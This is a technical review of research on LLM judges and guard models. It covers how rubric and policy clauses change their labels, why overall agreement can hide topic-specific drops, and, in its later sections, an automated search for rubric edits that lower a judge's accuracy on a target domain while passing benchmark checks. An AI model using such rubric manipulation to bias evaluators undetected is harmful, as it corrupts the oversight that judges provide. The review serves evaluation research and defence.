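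Capable judges mostly follow an instruction that goes against their usual habits, but those habits still affect some scores. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the scoring scale so that, for example, 1 meant excellent instead of 5. They then converted the scores back and compared them with the originals. They also ran each judge twice on the unchanged scale to measure its ordinary inconsistency. On a set of 1,600 summaries, GPT-5.4's scores matched 81.9% of the time after the reversal, against 86.2% when it repeated the task on the unchanged scale. For Gemma-4-31B the figures were 80.8% and 97.7%. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, the reversal reduced agreement by more than 2 percentage points in 30 of 35 combinations.

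Guard models, which check text against a written safety policy, show a more serious form of the problem. *LPG* (2026) took unsafe examples and deleted only the rules that each one violated, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% with step-by-step reasoning. DynaGuard-8B, a specialized guard model, did so in only 36%.

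*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports a stricter test on the guard model LPG. The researchers replaced the violated rule with a permissive version and left everything else unchanged, including the other rules and their order. The verdict changed in 7.1% of cases. But when asked which rule applied, the model reliably named the right one. So a judge that cites the medicines clause in its explanation has recognized the topic, but the clause may not have affected the label.

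Training probably explains part of this. Guard models often learn to associate certain kinds of content with fixed safety labels, according to *SingGuard* (2026), so new policy text in the prompt may not change their verdicts. Its remedy is to train the model on examples whose correct labels change with the policy. Judges trained on a fixed set of preferences might fail to follow new clauses for the same reason, but these experiments didn't test such judges.

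### Letting the clause decide the verdict

Other criteria can outweigh a clause even when the judge applies it correctly. The judges that Pan and colleagues tested tended to choose the response that was better on more criteria, even when the prompt ruled out deciding by majority vote. In the paracetamol example, the packet dose is more relevant and more helpful than the referral. A judge that counts criteria would weigh the medicines clause as one criterion against two and keep the correct label. The clause would matter more where the other criteria were evenly split, because it would then decide the label. Both predictions are inferences, because Pan and colleagues did not test topic-conditional clauses.

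Schematic adherence measures how closely a judge's overall verdicts follow its own scores on the separate criteria. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, calculate it by regression. For each sample, the judge gives a score $s_j$ on every criterion $j$ and an overall verdict $v$. One model predicts $v$ from a weighted sum of the scores. The other also includes their squares and products, with $e$ for the part left unexplained:

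$$v = a + \sum_{j} b_j s_j + \sum_{j \le k} c_{jk}\, s_j s_k + e$$

Schematic adherence is the share of the variation in a judge's overall verdicts that its criterion scores explain, measured as the higher $R^2$ of the two models that predict the verdicts from the scores. It ranged from 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini. The criterion scores left about 90% of the variation in DeepSeek-R1-32B's verdicts unexplained, at least as these two models combine them. A clause could therefore change that judge's score on one criterion and have little effect on its overall verdict.

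A low value can come from a judge not following the rubric, but also from random variation between verdicts or from a rule that the regression cannot represent, such as a topic-conditional clause. Such a clause changes the weights on one topic only, while the regression fits the same weights to every topic, so a judge that followed the clause perfectly could score lower. A high value doesn't prove that a judge follows the rubric either. If a judge forms an overall impression and gives every criterion a similar score, those scores will predict its verdict very well, whatever the rubric requires. Both judges are also old, so the range may not describe current ones.

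### One added sentence about reclaimed slurs

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) contains the closest test of a single clause. Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur by using it among themselves with pride or affection, and moderation systems often mistake this for abuse. The researchers used 300 English-language social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had labeled each post, and the researchers used the majority label (reclaimed or derogatory) as the reference.

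One of the systems was ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model that reads a written policy and returns the probability that a post violates it. Chance and Chang used it to score the posts under its documented hate-speech policy, then added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation and scored them again. The added statement works like a topic-conditional clause because it should change the scores of reclaimed uses but not derogatory ones.

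The violation score fell by an average of 0.13 on reclaimed uses, as intended, but also by 0.06 on derogatory uses. This spillover varied by slur. For the n-word, scores fell almost as much on derogatory uses (0.13) as on reclaimed ones (0.15). For the b-word, scores fell more on derogatory uses (0.05) than on the reclaimed uses the clause was meant to protect (0.02).

ShieldGemma did not get better at telling the two uses apart, although its F1 score for finding reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain of any system in the study. F1 combines the share of reclaimed posts that the system finds with the share of its "reclaimed" labels that are correct. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a system that called every post reclaimed would have an F1 of about 0.74. ShieldGemma had flagged too many posts, and lowering all the scores corrected some of these errors. Chance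 and Chang draw the same conclusion, and warn that the amended policy makes the model more likely to miss real abuse.

The clause therefore had an effect, but a modest and poorly targeted one. ShieldGemma flags a post when its score exceeds 0.5, so a drop of 0.13 changes the decision only for posts that previously scored between 0.50 and 0.63. The experiment had no control with an unrelated sentence appended, so adding any text might have caused some of the drop. The topic is also unusually hard to recognize, because whether a slur is reclaimed depends on who is speaking, which the post may not reveal. A judge could probably tell more easily whether a question concerns medicines.

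This kind of spillover could do more damage to pass-or-fail decisions than to preference labels, although nobody measured comparisons here. If a judge scores two responses separately and prefers the one with the higher score, the label can change only if one score drops more than the other. In the ShieldGemma experiment, the difference between the two drops averaged 0.07.

Chance and Chang also gave general-purpose models definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. Most of the labels Gemma 2 changed were corrections, while Llama 3 and WildChat introduced more errors than they fixed. Explanations for both labels borrowed wording from the definitions, and words from the definition of reclaimed use appeared prominently even in explanations for calling a post derogatory. This is another reason not to treat a judge's explanation as proof that the judge followed a clause.

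### Why a whole rubric can have a much larger effect

These results can be reconciled with *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026), which found that changing a rubric's content can move the pass rate of correct outputs from 2% to 100%. The two sets of results seem to conflict, but the experiments differ in several ways that affect how much influence the rubric has.

The format of the rubric is the best-documented difference. Asgari and colleagues used checklists in which an output had to pass every check, so doing well on other criteria couldn't make up for one failure. When they gave the judge ten such checks as one paragraph on a different task, 75% of faithful responses passed, compared with 41% under the checklist. A clause in an ordinary pairwise rubric is more like a sentence in that paragraph. The judge also has to attend to other criteria at the same time.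 When Peng and colleagues put four or five criteria about a coding record into one call, every model they tested lost accuracy, often by more than 10 percentage points.

Asgari and colleagues also used far more capable judges, three Claude 5.5 models, than the Qwen judge in the HealthBench experiment. They found that changing the judge usually mattered little, but their judges all came from one family. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared 10 reasoning models on 600 question-answer pairs and found that the choice of judge could matter more than the prompt. A detailed prompt reduced leniency by 28.9 percentage points, while switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points.

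The range from 2% to 100% compares whole rubrics with different requirements, and the drifted rubrics of Ding and colleagues were complete rewrites. Neither result shows how much of the effect one sentence could produce.

Judges may also follow a clause better when it agrees with their existing leaning. The Qwen judge recorded a violation for at least 87% of the original criteria on Gemma's responses, so most of the expected reversals required it to become more lenient. The guard models likewise had to accept content that they would normally flag. In the checklist experiment, by contrast, the strictest rubrics included requirements that weren't in the task, and the judge only had to notice that the content was missing. These results fit the explanation but don't prove it, because none of the experiments gave the same judge matched clauses in opposite directions.

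If judges are more likely to follow clauses that match their existing preferences, the effect on label bias is mixed. A judge that is already cautious about medical questions would readily follow the medicines clause, but the clause would change fewer labels because the judge would have chosen the referral in many of those comparisons anyway. The clause could change more labels from a judge that normally prefers direct answers, but that judge may not follow it. Such failures could be less common with more capable judges, since a judge that follows a sound clause more reliably will probably also follow a biased one.

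## Why can overall agreement hold steady while one topic's labels shift?

Overall agreement is an average over all the comparisons in a benchmark, so each topic counts in proportion to its share. If 2% of the comparisons concern medicines, a biased clause about medicines can make many of those labels wrong while barely changing overall agreement. Overall agreement can also hold steady because the benchmark has no questions about medicines, or because the new rubric improves enough labels on other topics to offset the errors.

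### The arithmetic of an average

Suppose that $n$ of a benchmark's $N$ comparisons concern the topic, so the topic's share is $s = n/N$. Let $A_T$ be the agreement on those comparisons and $A_E$ the agreement everywhere else. The judge then matches the reference label $nA_T$ times on the topic and $(N-n)A_E$ times elsewhere. Adding these and dividing by $N$ gives the overall agreement:

$$A = sA_T + (1-s)A_E$$

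A developer who checks an edit runs the old and new rubrics on the same comparisons, so $s$ stays the same. Subtracting the old value of $A$ from the new one leaves

$$\Delta A = s\,\Delta A_T + (1-s)\,\Delta A_E$$

This is an identity, so it holds for any judge and any rubric. The invented figures below show three ways agreement on medicines can fall by 30 percentage points while overall agreement hardly changes.

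| Case | Medicines' share of the benchmark | Change on medicines | Change elsewhere | Change in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small share | 2% | −30 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Topic absent | 0% | −30, but only in use | 0 | 0 |
| Gains elsewhere | 20% | −30 | +7.5 | 0 |

A topic can change overall agreement by at most its share of the benchmark. If 2% of the items are about medicines, the judge could go from getting every medicines label right to getting every one wrong, and overall agreement would fall by only 2 points. Shares this small are normal for sensitive content. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, drew 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky and judged 2.7% of them unsafe. On a benchmark with that mix, a 30-point fall in agreement on unsafe posts would lower overall agreement by about 0.8 points.

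If the topic is absent, $s$ is zero and the benchmark gives no information about it, however large the benchmark is. A topic can also be effectively absent when the benchmark includes questions about it. Suppose the benchmark has 50 questions about medicines, but none has one response that states a dose and another that refers the user to a pharmacist. The medicines clause then can't change any labels, as with the question about storing antibiotic syrup. The relevant share is therefore the comparisons on which the clause could change the label.

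Gains on other topics can hide a loss on one topic, however large that topic is. Such gains are quite likely when someone revises several parts of a rubric at once, and they may be real. In the last row of the table, the new rubric is better than the old one on 80% of the comparisons and much worse on the other 20%. A developer who looks only at overall agreement would conclude that the two rubrics are equally good.

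### Six lost labels in a thousand

In an invented benchmark of 1,000 comparisons, 20 are about medicines. Under the old rubric, the judge matches the reference label on 16 of those 20 (80%) and on 734 of the other 980, or 750 in all (75%). An editor then adds the broad medicines clause. The judge now matches only 10 of the 20 (50%), while its results on the other 980 stay the same. Overall agreement falls by 0.6 points, to 744 matches (74.4%).

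That is well within the usual margin of error. The standard error of an agreement rate of 75% on 1,000 comparisons is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{1000}} \approx 0.014$$

or about 1.4 points. If the developer replaced the benchmark with another 1,000 comparisons of the same kind, the total would typically move by more than the clause moved it. With 10,000 comparisons and the same mix of topics, the standard error would shrink to about 0.4 points, but the fall would still be 0.6.

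The standard error allows too much room for chance here because both rubrics ran on the same comparisons, so it makes more sense to compare the labels item by item. The developer counts the comparisons on which the judge used to match the reference and no longer does (losses) and those on which it matches only now (gains). If the edit made no real difference to agreement, each change would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. A split as uneven as six losses and no gains would then be as unlikely as six coin tosses all landing the same way. That probability is $2 \times (1/2)^6$, or about 0.03, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the developer would notice the change.

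This works only if nothing else changes, but other labels nearly always do, even in an identical rerun. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times on the same 50 prompts at temperature zero, which is meant to make output repeatable. The verdict changed on an average of 6.4% of items, although the same chatbot won overall in all ten runs. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts. A rerun changed 21.2% of the outcomes. Between the first two runs, 56 outcomes moved toward one model and 49 toward the other, so the overall score moved by only about a point.

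Rates like these quickly bury the six lost labels. The table assumes that unrelated changes split evenly between losses and gains.

| Unrelated changes per 1,000 comparisons | Losses | Gains | Probability of a split at least this uneven by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 30 | 21 | 15 | 0.4 |
| 64 (the rate in Ayyagari's test) | 38 | 32 | 0.55 |
| 212 (the rate in Yorke's test) | 112 | 106 | 0.7 |

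Yorke's rate is probably high for most purposes, because the two models were closely matched and an outcome could also move into or out of a tie. But 30 changes in 1,000 is a modest assumption for an edit to the rubric. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), a small change to the judge's prompt altered 24 of 299 verdicts (8%), with no dominant direction.

Sorting the changed labels by topic would help much more than counting them. If 30 unrelated changes fell at random, on average fewer than one would be among the 20 medicines comparisons, so six losses there would stand out. But the developer has to know which topic to look at, and 20 comparisons is a small sample for a test.

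### Playlist requests and the Policy-as-Prompt experiment

Overall agreement can hide a problem on one topic only if the label changes cluster, because random changes leave every topic's agreement roughly where it was. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues at Spotify (2025) found signs of such clustering in content moderation in *Policy-as-Prompt*. They worked with moderators from a large music platform to build a set of 2,115 playlist requests. Each request had one reference label, either "not violating" or a category of violation. The paper reports on six of the sixteen categories: not violating, harm, self-harm, hate, sexual content and jailbreak (an attempt to get around a model's safeguards).

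The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini a short instruction and a description of each category, and it assigned every request to one of them. They then rewrote the descriptions in five styles while trying to keep the meaning. One version altered the punctuation, one used bullet points, one was concise, one was verbose, and one was worded for human annotators. They ran each version five times. *Policy-as-Prompt*, a conference talk on the same work, reports overall accuracy between 75% and 81% (Palla, 2025). The version with bullet points did best and the verbose one did worst.

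The punctuated and concise versions had almost the same overall accuracy, 78.90% and 78.97%, a difference of one or two requests out of 2,115 that was not statistically significant (p = 0.631). Yet their accuracy differed by category. The paper shows these differences in a chart and gives a figure only for another pair of prompts, in a follow-up with larger models. In that follow-up, the version for human annotators was about five points more accurate on hate than the structured version, although their average accuracy was nearly the same. If that average weights every request equally, this implies that the annotator version did worse on some other categories.

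Scores for "not violating" and self-harm stayed fairly stable across all the styles, while those for jailbreak, harm and illegal goods varied markedly.

The experiment is limited as evidence about biased clauses. The model classified single requests instead of comparing responses, and the researchers rewrote whole policies instead of adding a clause aimed at one topic. The data description also omits the number of requests in each category. In a category with 100 requests, a five-point shift would be five requests, which could be partly noise. Still, the rewrites weren't meant to shift any category. A clause written for one topic should produce a more concentrated change than a restyled policy does, provided the judge obeys it.

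### Related results from 2026

No study from 2026 appears to have repeated the playlist experiment, but several tested parts of it. The closest is *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026). Its judges read a record of an AI agent's actions together with a safety policy and returned "safe" or "unsafe". The researchers reworded the policy, and three annotators had to agree that each rewrite kept the meaning. The researchers also reran the original prompt and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed without any rewording.

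Weng and colleagues found that three of four small judges changed significantly more verdicts after a policy rewrite than after a rerun. The largest excess was about 10% of verdicts, for Gemini 3 Flash, when only the policy's sentence structure changed. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the excess reached 9.1% when the policy's exceptions moved from the individual rules to a section at the front. The affected topics differed by judge. GPT-5.4-mini was most sensitive on operational and ethical risks, Claude Haiku 4.5 on privacy and operational risks, and DeepSeek-V3.2 on unauthorized access, while Gemini 3 Flash was sensitive throughout. A benchmark that covers one judge's weak topics may therefore miss another's. Some of these topics had as few as 15 records, so the pattern is tentative. A larger judge, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no excess changes. A changed verdict can raise or lower agreement, so these results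 don't show that agreement held steady.

*Safety-Flag* (2026) separates the kinds of error. One rewording of a moderation policy cut the false-alarm rate of Llama-3.1-8B, a small older model, from 97% to 49% on one benchmark, from 68% to 45% on a second, and only from 100% to 93% on a third. A developer who had checked only the third would have badly underestimated the effect. But the same rewording changed each of Qwen2.5-7B's error rates by at most 4 percentage points, so the effect depends heavily on the model.

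For judges that compare responses, the best evidence comes from Yorke. New criteria that put accuracy first moved the overall score by only 0.49 points but changed 26.9% of outcomes, 6.7 points more than reruns would explain. Another edit told the judge that the task was coding assistance, although about half the prompts were mathematics problems. The excess over reruns was 5.5 points on mathematics and 2.2 points on coding, and the coding figure could be chance. So a sentence about one topic may affect judgments on another topic more. There were no human labels, so we can't tell whether the new outcomes were better.

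Accuracy on medical questions can also hold steady while individual answers change. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) gave language models multiple-choice questions in several equivalent formats. On Med-HALT, a medical benchmark, accuracy varied by less than half a point, but the answers to more than half the questions changed with the format. Ganesh and colleagues call this prompt multiplicity. However, these models were right less than a third of the time, so much of the variation was probably guessing, and a competent judge should vary less.

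Majumdar and colleagues varied how much of Bluesky's policy their models received. On average across many posts, 95–96% of each model's decisions stayed the same. But detailed rules also roughly halved the share of random posts that models flagged. Both findings can be true because models flag few random posts, so halving that share changes few decisions.

### When the reference labels are weak

On a narrow topic, the reference labels we have so far treated as a fixed standard are often the weakest part of the benchmark. When they are, high agreement with them may mean little.

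With only 20 medicines comparisons, each mistaken reference label moves agreement on the slice by 5 points. The labels may also be lopsided. If the reference favors the stated dose in 16 of the 20, a judge that always picks the dose scores 80%, even though it would fail every question about drug interactions. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) report a real case in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. On a set of chatbot replies rated on several criteria, a predictor that ignored the replies matched 60.0% of the human ratings, while three language-model judges that read them matched between 39.2% and 54.6%.

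Experts may also disagree about the right label. Majumdar and colleagues labeled 4,000 posts with high consistency (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81). But when two of them chose the better decision on posts where two models had disagreed, their kappa was 0.27. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 64 versions of a labeling prompt and found that they often disagreed most on texts that had also divided human coders, though this varied by model. An edit to a rubric may therefore have its largest effect on the comparisons where the reference label is least certain. If agreement falls there, the developer can't easily tell a biased clause from a reasonable difference of opinion.

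Finally, the labelers may have followed a convention that isn't in the rubric. Rao and Callison-Burch found that language-model judges agreed more with one another than with human raters on all seven of their data sets with graded scales. On six of them, every judge gave lower average scores than the raters did. Unstated conventions could explain this, but so could errors in the labels.

Labeling conventions also change. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li et al., 2026) describes 50,000 social media posts about conflict between men and women, 10,000 of which received a different label after a policy change. A judge that matched every old label would match only 80% of the new ones.

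A convention among annotators can even make a biased clause look like an improvement. Suppose the annotators who labeled the 20 medicines comparisons habitually preferred referrals, while the pharmacists whom the developer trusts would usually choose the packet dose. The broad clause would then raise agreement with the benchmark's labels on medicines and lower agreement with the pharmacists. Splitting the benchmark results by topic would not reveal the problem, because it would show only the gain.

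## Can a search over rubric wordings find clauses that bias labels and keep agreement?

A search can find whole rubrics that bias labels and roughly keep agreement, but nobody appears to have tested a search that changes only one narrow clause. Ding and colleagues used an automated search to find rubrics that roughly kept a judge's agreement on a benchmark but lowered it on a target domain, by 4.6 to 27.9 percentage points in their main experiments. The rubric with the largest effect applies different rules to different kinds of request, but differences between the datasets could explain the size of that effect as well as the wording.

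Searching over rubric wordings is ordinary practice. *SPLICE* (2026), which presents a method for improving prompts automatically, includes a search for a judge rubric that produces ratings of chatbot responses matching human ratings. Under the rubric the search found, low scores on two of the five criteria no longer reduce a response's overall score. A developer therefore has no special reason to be suspicious when an optimizer returns a rubric with new priorities.

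There is much less evidence on searches that aim to lower agreement. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review of attacks on judges, groups rubric manipulation with training-data poisoning. Its account of rubric manipulation relies on Ding and colleagues' study, which they also presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, as *When Rubrics Backfire*.

### What counts as drift

The study keeps the judge, the requests and the responses fixed. The editor can change only the rubric, but has samples of labeled comparisons from both the benchmark and the target domain.

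Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the original rubric and $\mathcal{R}'$ the edited one. Rubric-induced preference drift occurs if two conditions hold:

$$\mathrm{Agr}_{\text{target}}(\mathcal{R}') < \mathrm{Agr}_{\text{target}}(\mathcal{R}) - \tau$$

$$\mathrm{Agr}_{\text{bench}}(\mathcal{R}') \ge \mathrm{Agr}_{\text{bench}}(\mathcal{R}) - \epsilon$$

Here $\mathrm{Agr}$ is the judge's agreement with the reference labels, $\tau$ is a margin greater than zero and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance that may be zero. Suppose a developer sets $\tau$ at 3 points and $\epsilon$ at 1 point. Then an edit that lowers target agreement from 70% to 65% and benchmark agreement from 75% to 74.5% counts as drift. If benchmark agreement fell to 72% instead, the edit would fail the developer's check and wouldn't count as drift.

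The definition sets no threshold for either number, so even a tiny fall can qualify, and the size of the fall matters more than whether the edit qualifies. The definition also doesn't depend on the editor's intentions or the form of the edit, so a general preference for short answers can meet both conditions as easily as a clause about medicines.

For each pair of domains, the search could use 2,000 labeled comparisons from each domain, 1,000 to develop rubrics and 1,000 to choose the final one. Ding and colleagues tested the chosen rubric on another 1,000 from each. They call the editor's samples limited, but anyone who checked the rubric on 1,000 target labels would notice a fall of 27.9 points. The setting therefore requires an editor who knows more about the target domain than the reviewer does. This could be a contractor who has collected labels privately, but not an employee who shares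 all data with the reviewers.

The benchmark also omits the target domain, so the experiments don't show whether a search could hide a drop on a topic the benchmark covers.

### Results with the Qwen judge

The main experiments used four pairs of domains, two for helpfulness and two for harmlessness. The helpfulness pairs used UltraFeedback, a collection of rated responses, as the benchmark and two categories of user comparisons from the website Chatbot Arena as the targets. The harmlessness pairs combined Anthropic's hh-rlhf, *PKU-SafeRLHF* and *RMB*. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) contains responses from Llama-family models to mostly model-written prompts. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses prompts from real users and responses from 14 models.

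The table gives the agreement of Qwen3-14B, the judge used in the search, under the original rubric and the one the search found.

| Pair | Benchmark | Target domain | Benchmark agreement | Target agreement | Change on target (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-Real | UltraFeedback | Chatbot Arena, real-world requests | 0.728 → 0.732 | 0.619 → 0.524 | −9.5 |
| Ultra-Creative | UltraFeedback | Chatbot Arena, creative writing | 0.728 → 0.721 | 0.591 → 0.545 | −4.6 |
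| SafeRLHF-RMB | PKU-SafeRLHF | RMB | 0.686 → 0.706 | 0.826 → 0.547 | −27.9 |
| Anthropic-SafeRLHF | hh-rlhf | PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.674 → 0.691 | 0.698 → 0.627 | −7.1 |

On three of the four pairs, a developer who looked only at the benchmark would have seen a small improvement. On the fourth, Ultra-Creative, benchmark agreement fell by 0.7 points, well within ordinary variation.

Even the smallest fall on a target, 4.6 points, is unlikely to be due to chance. On 1,000 comparisons, it means that the judge lost 46 more matches than it gained. If 200 labels had changed at random, losses and gains would typically differ by the square root of 200, or about 14. With 400 random changes, they would typically differ by 20.

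The helpfulness results look worse when measured against the 50% that guessing would give than they do from the raw drops alone. On Ultra-Real, the judge's lead over guessing fell from 11.9 points to 2.4, a loss of 80%. On SafeRLHF-RMB, it fell from 32.6 points to 4.7, a loss of 86%. On the other two pairs, the lead fell by 51% (Ultra-Creative) and 36% (Anthropic-SafeRLHF).

Zhou and colleagues tested 19 models on RMB. In paired comparisons on harmlessness, GPT-4o, one of the two best, matched 81.4% of the labels, and the weakest model matched 54.5%. By changing only the rubric, the search lowered Qwen3-14B from about GPT-4o's level to about that of the weakest model.

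None of the rubrics pushed target agreement below 50%. An average close to 50% could mean that the judge became almost random on every topic, or that it reversed its labels on some topics and kept them on others. A biased topic-conditional clause would produce the second pattern. Ding and colleagues give only one agreement figure for each target domain, so we can't tell which pattern occurred.

### Transfer to other judges

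Ding and colleagues applied the same rubrics to two other judges, Gemma-3-27B and DeepSeek-V3. They also repeated the search with a smaller judge, Gemma-3-12B, and tested the resulting rubrics on all three judges. The table shows the change in target agreement, in percentage points.

| Pair | Qwen search: Gemma-3-27B | Qwen search: DeepSeek-V3 | Gemma search: Gemma-3-12B | Gemma search: Gemma-3-27B | Gemma search: DeepSeek-V3 |
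|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-Real | −5.2 | −7.0 | −4.4 | −5.0 | −8.9 |
| Ultra-Creative | −2.1 | −4.9 | −5.5 | −3.9 | −7.5 |
| SafeRLHF-RMB | −21.7 | −18.8 | −12.6 | −21.0 | −4.2 |
| Anthropic-SafeRLHF | −3.2 | −3.9 | −7.6 | −7.3 | −1.1 |

Target agreement fell in all 20 cases, but falls of 1.1 and 2.1 points are too small to mean much. Gemma-3-27B and DeepSeek-V3 judged with the original rubrics in both sets of experiments, and each model's agreement on the same domain differed by up to 2.3 points between the two sets.

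Ding and colleagues call the Gemma search's harmlessness results weaker and more mixed, but they are describing the gap between benchmark and target agreement. On SafeRLHF-RMB, Gemma-3-12B started at 61.7% agreement on the benchmark and 71.9% on the target, a gap of 10.2 points. With the new rubric, it had 64.8% and 59.3%, a gap of 5.5 points. The gap narrowed because target agreement fell 12.6 points, from above benchmark agreement to below it. That drop is still a serious failure for a developer who wants correct labels in the target domain.

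The strength of transfer varied. The SafeRLHF-RMB rubric from the Gemma search lowered Gemma-3-27B's score by 21.0 points but DeepSeek-V3's by only 4.2, perhaps because the two Gemma models share tendencies that DeepSeek-V3 lacks. DeepSeek-V3 isn't a fully independent test either, because it also wrote the rubrics.

Some rubrics did slightly worse on the benchmark with a new judge. The largest loss was 2.0 points, for DeepSeek-V3 on Ultra-Real after the Gemma search, and a developer with a strict rule would have rejected that rubric. But on SafeRLHF-RMB, the rubric from the Qwen search lowered Gemma-3-27B's target agreement by 21.7 points while raising its benchmark agreement by 8.5, so a benchmark check with this second judge would have made the rubric look better.

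### Which rubrics were topic-conditional

The original harmlessness rubric has the judge apply the same three criteria to every request. The rubric the search found for SafeRLHF-RMB has the judge classify the user's intent first. If the intent is harmful, the judge prefers a plain refusal to a response that adds explanation or suggests lawful alternatives. If the request is harmless or fictional, the judge prefers accurate and helpful engagement. This rubric has both parts of a topic-conditional clause, a trigger and a preference.

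The trigger is very broad, however. RMB's harmlessness prompts are red-teaming prompts, written to provoke harmful answers. Ji and colleagues generated prompts separately for 19 categories of harm, from insults to cybercrime. Most requests in both the benchmark and the target probably count as harmful, so the same rule applies to most of each, and the condition can't be what separates them.

The difference between RMB and PKU-SafeRLHF probably lies in their responses and labels. RMB's labels often rank two harmless responses, and Zhou and colleagues point out that a request about self-harm calls for care as well as a refusal. A curt refusal could easily lose such a comparison. For PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues took responses from base models that they had fine-tuned on general instructions, and these models probably complied with harmful requests more often. When one response refuses and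 the other complies, a preference for plain refusals usually gives the right label. The same rule could therefore help on PKU-SafeRLHF and do great damage on RMB. This explanation is an inference from how the two groups built their datasets, and Ding and colleagues did not test it.

The Anthropic-SafeRLHF rubric mostly judges responses by how useful they would be to someone who wanted to cause harm. It also has a clause that applies only to requests for harmful generalizations about groups of people, which is the closest thing in the study to a narrow topic-conditional clause. Ding and colleagues do not report this clause's effect separately, so it could account for much or none of the 7.1-point fall.

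One example from this pair has nothing to do with groups. A user asks the chatbot whether it cheats when playing games. One response says it never would and explains why cheating is unfair, and the other just says no. The reference label favors the first response, and the judge chose it too under the original rubric. Under the new rubric, the judge wrote that the question wasn't harmful but still chose the shorter answer because it engaged less with the premise. A preference meant for dangerous requests seems to have affected a harmless one, but the rubric's general instructions also favor less engagement and may explain the choice instead.

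The two helpfulness rubrics are hardly conditional. They favor direct, concise answers on almost every request and make an exception when the user asks for more. That exception depends on the user's instructions rather than the topic.

A general preference for shorter answers can still shift labels in one domain and not in another. If people prefer the shorter answer about as often as the longer one on the benchmark, the gains and losses in agreement roughly cancel out. If people in the target domain usually prefer the longer answer, most of the changed labels reduce agreement. A reviewer who looked only for clauses with an "if" would have passed both helpfulness rubrics.

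The new preference isn't always clearly wrong. In one case from the study, a user asks for a short answer about which service to restart after repeatedly suspending a Debian laptop. The judge chose the response that offered more possible fixes under the original rubric, and the one that named a single service under the new rubric. Many people would say the second choice follows the user's request better, though Ding and colleagues present the change as drift.

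### Why the largest fall doesn't isolate the condition

The experiments can't show that conditions make drift worse. The most clearly conditional rubric, from SafeRLHF-RMB, had by far the largest effect, but each pair produced a different rubric and tested it on different data. SafeRLHF-RMB also had the most room to fall, since the judge started at 82.6% on its target and at 69.8% or less on the others.

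The size of the drop in target agreement depended heavily on the choice of data. When the pair was reversed, with RMB as the benchmark and PKU-SafeRLHF as the target, the search lowered target agreement by only 1.6 points, from 69.0% to 67.4%. A rubric now had to keep its agreement on RMB to be accepted. With hh-rlhf as the benchmark and the same target, the drop was 7.1 points. Reversing that pair reduced the drop to 3.2 points, and a third helpfulness pair, with problem-solving requests as the target, had a drop of 3.9 points.

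The outcome also depended on the rewriting method. Ding and colleagues tried two other methods for the same purpose. On SafeRLHF-RMB, the first lowered target agreement by 23.9 points but also lost 1.9 points on the benchmark, while the second lowered target agreement by only 2.8 points. On Anthropic-SafeRLHF, the second method lowered target agreement by 8.5 points, more than the main search did.

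RMB's reference labels come from scores by GPT-4 Turbo, although Ding and colleagues describe all their collections as human preferences. On a sample of harmlessness comparisons, those labels matched human annotators 78.0% of the time. The judge's agreement with GPT-4 Turbo therefore fell by 27.9 points, and its agreement with people could have fallen by less.

A rough calculation shows by how much. Let $a$ be the judge's agreement with the RMB labels, and suppose that GPT-4 Turbo's mistakes are unrelated to the judge's. The judge then matches a human label when it agrees with a correct RMB label or disagrees with a wrong one:

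$$a_{\text{human}} = 0.78\,a + 0.22\,(1-a)$$

Agreement with people would fall by 15.6 points, from about 68% to 53%, which is still the largest fall in the study. But the assumption may well be wrong, because language models often share preferences that people don't have. If the original judge had matched some of GPT-4 Turbo's mistakes, part of the measured fall would come from correcting those mistakes.

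Ding and colleagues compared only complete rewrites of the rubric. To isolate the effect of a topic-conditional clause, researchers would have to give the same judge the same comparisons under two rubrics that differ only in that clause.

### Drift by accident and drift by design

*When Rubrics Backfire* presents the 27.9-point fall in its abstract as a result of natural-looking refinements that pass standard checks, but doesn't mention there that the search was designed to find rubrics with low target agreement. How often ordinary editing leads to such a fall is a separate question, and two of the study's baselines bear on it.

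The more informative baseline used the same kind of search but optimized only for benchmark agreement. On SafeRLHF-RMB, it raised the judge's target agreement from 0.826 to 0.850, while the deliberate search lowered it to 0.547, so nearly all of that fall seems to be deliberate. On helpfulness, benchmark-only optimization lowered target agreement slightly. On Anthropic-SafeRLHF, target agreement fell from 0.698 to 0.651, or 4.7 points, compared with 7.1 points for the deliberate search. Much of the drift on that pair could therefore have been unintentional.

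The 4.7-point fall may overstate how far agreement would drop by accident. Ding and colleagues write that all their methods chose the final rubric for low target agreement from among those that passed the benchmark check, but also that the benchmark-only method used no target data during its search. It is therefore unclear how that method's final rubric was chosen. If it was chosen for low target agreement, an honest developer using the same search would usually have seen a smaller fall. The gain on SafeRLHF-RMB would then be more striking, because even a rubric chosen for its poor target results did better than the original.

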